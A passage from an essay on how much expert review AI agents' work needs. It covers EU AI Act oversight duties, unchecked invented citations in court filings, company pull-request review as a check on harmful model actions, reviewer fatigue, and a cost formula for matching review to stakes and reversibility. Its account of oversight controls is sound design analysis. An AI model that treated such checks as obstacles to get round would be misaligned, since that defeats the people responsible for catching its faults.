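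Article 26 also requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it sets no minimum time for a review. An agent that fixes a billing program would usually fall outside these duties, which are also not yet in force. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

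None of these rules lets an AI system take responsibility in a person's place. It is much less clear whether requiring a signature leads to careful checking. Courts have found invented citations in hundreds of filings since *Mata*, although Rule 11 was in force throughout. The rule may have prevented many more, but these cases show that lawyers sometimes sign without checking the citations, even when their own reputation and money are at risk.

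Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists reviews of pull requests among the measures that can block harmful actions by its models. It also includes Claude's own review of the misalignment risk assessment, which may find errors but can't replace a responsible person. Meta, by contrast, automates the review of code changes it considers low-risk. Comparing companies would not show which policy works better, because a company with dangerous work may have both stricter sign-off and more serious faults.

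### The case against expert sign-off everywhere

Requiring an expert to sign off on everything would waste much of the time agents save. Experts are scarce, and reviewing a harmless internal memo leaves them less time to review a payment system. If signing becomes routine, the signature may also give people false confidence in work that nobody has read.

Tired or bored reviewers miss more faults, and better AI could make this worse by making faults rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. These percentages won't apply to reading code, which is a different task, but a reviewer who has approved 200 good changes in a row could easily stop expecting a bad one. Planting faults might help here too, by giving reviewers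 something to find.

Experts can also be biased against AI work. The Czech lawyers gave documents lower scores when they thought AI had written them. Hiding the source would remove that bias, but it would also stop reviewers from looking for typical AI faults such as invented citations. An organisation could have one person judge the text without knowing its source and another check the references.

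AI already does better than the available experts in some work. Law professors, for example, preferred its answers to their colleagues'. In such cases, an expert's veto can do more harm than good. Suppose an agent gets 98 of 100 items right, and the reviewer catches half of the wrong ones but also rejects 10% of the right ones. The reviewer then stops one bad item and about ten good ones. Even before counting the reviewer's time, the review is worthwhile only if letting a bad item through does about ten times as much harm as rejecting a good one. That may well be true of a dose of medicine but probably not of a product description.

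A reviewer can do less damage if they must point to a specific fault before rejecting work. An AI critique can help them find one, but they then have to check that the fault is real.

### Matching the review to stakes and reversibility

A simple calculation shows where an expert's time does most good. Let L be the loss from one undetected fault. Ignoring good work that the reviewer wrongly rejects, checking an item pays off if

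cost of the check < d × r × L

Suppose a check costs $20 and the reviewer catches half of the faults. One agent writes customer emails, and 1% of them contain a mistake that costs $5 to fix. Checking an email saves 2.5 cents on average, far less than the check costs. Another agent sends large payments, and one in 10,000 goes wrong and loses $1 million. Checking a payment saves $50 on average, which is more than the check costs. An overseer who looked only at error rates would check the emails instead, because they go wrong a hundred times more often.

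Reversibility matters because it limits the loss. If a company can undo a mistake within minutes, L is small even when the system is important. The level of review could follow both:

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Automated checks and occasional spot checks | A quick read of every item before release |
| High stakes | Expert review, then release to a few users first | Expert sign-off on every item, with a second independent check |

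A second check helps most if the reviewers don't rely on each other. Two people who each catch half of the faults independently will together catch 75% on average. If the second person just trusts the first, the two together still catch only 50%.

A mistake is easy to undo only if somebody notices it in time. The agent's change to the billing program needed an expert's review, even though it was small and seems to belong in the left-hand column. Restoring the old version takes a minute, but nobody notices the copied tax calculation until the wrong invoices have gone out.

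Neither the agent nor the person waiting for the result should decide how much review the work gets. Someone who knows the system can set the rules in advance, for example that a specialist must approve any change to tax, payments or access rights. The agent can work freely on a copy of the program, where its mistakes affect nobody, and the specialist reviews the change before it goes live.
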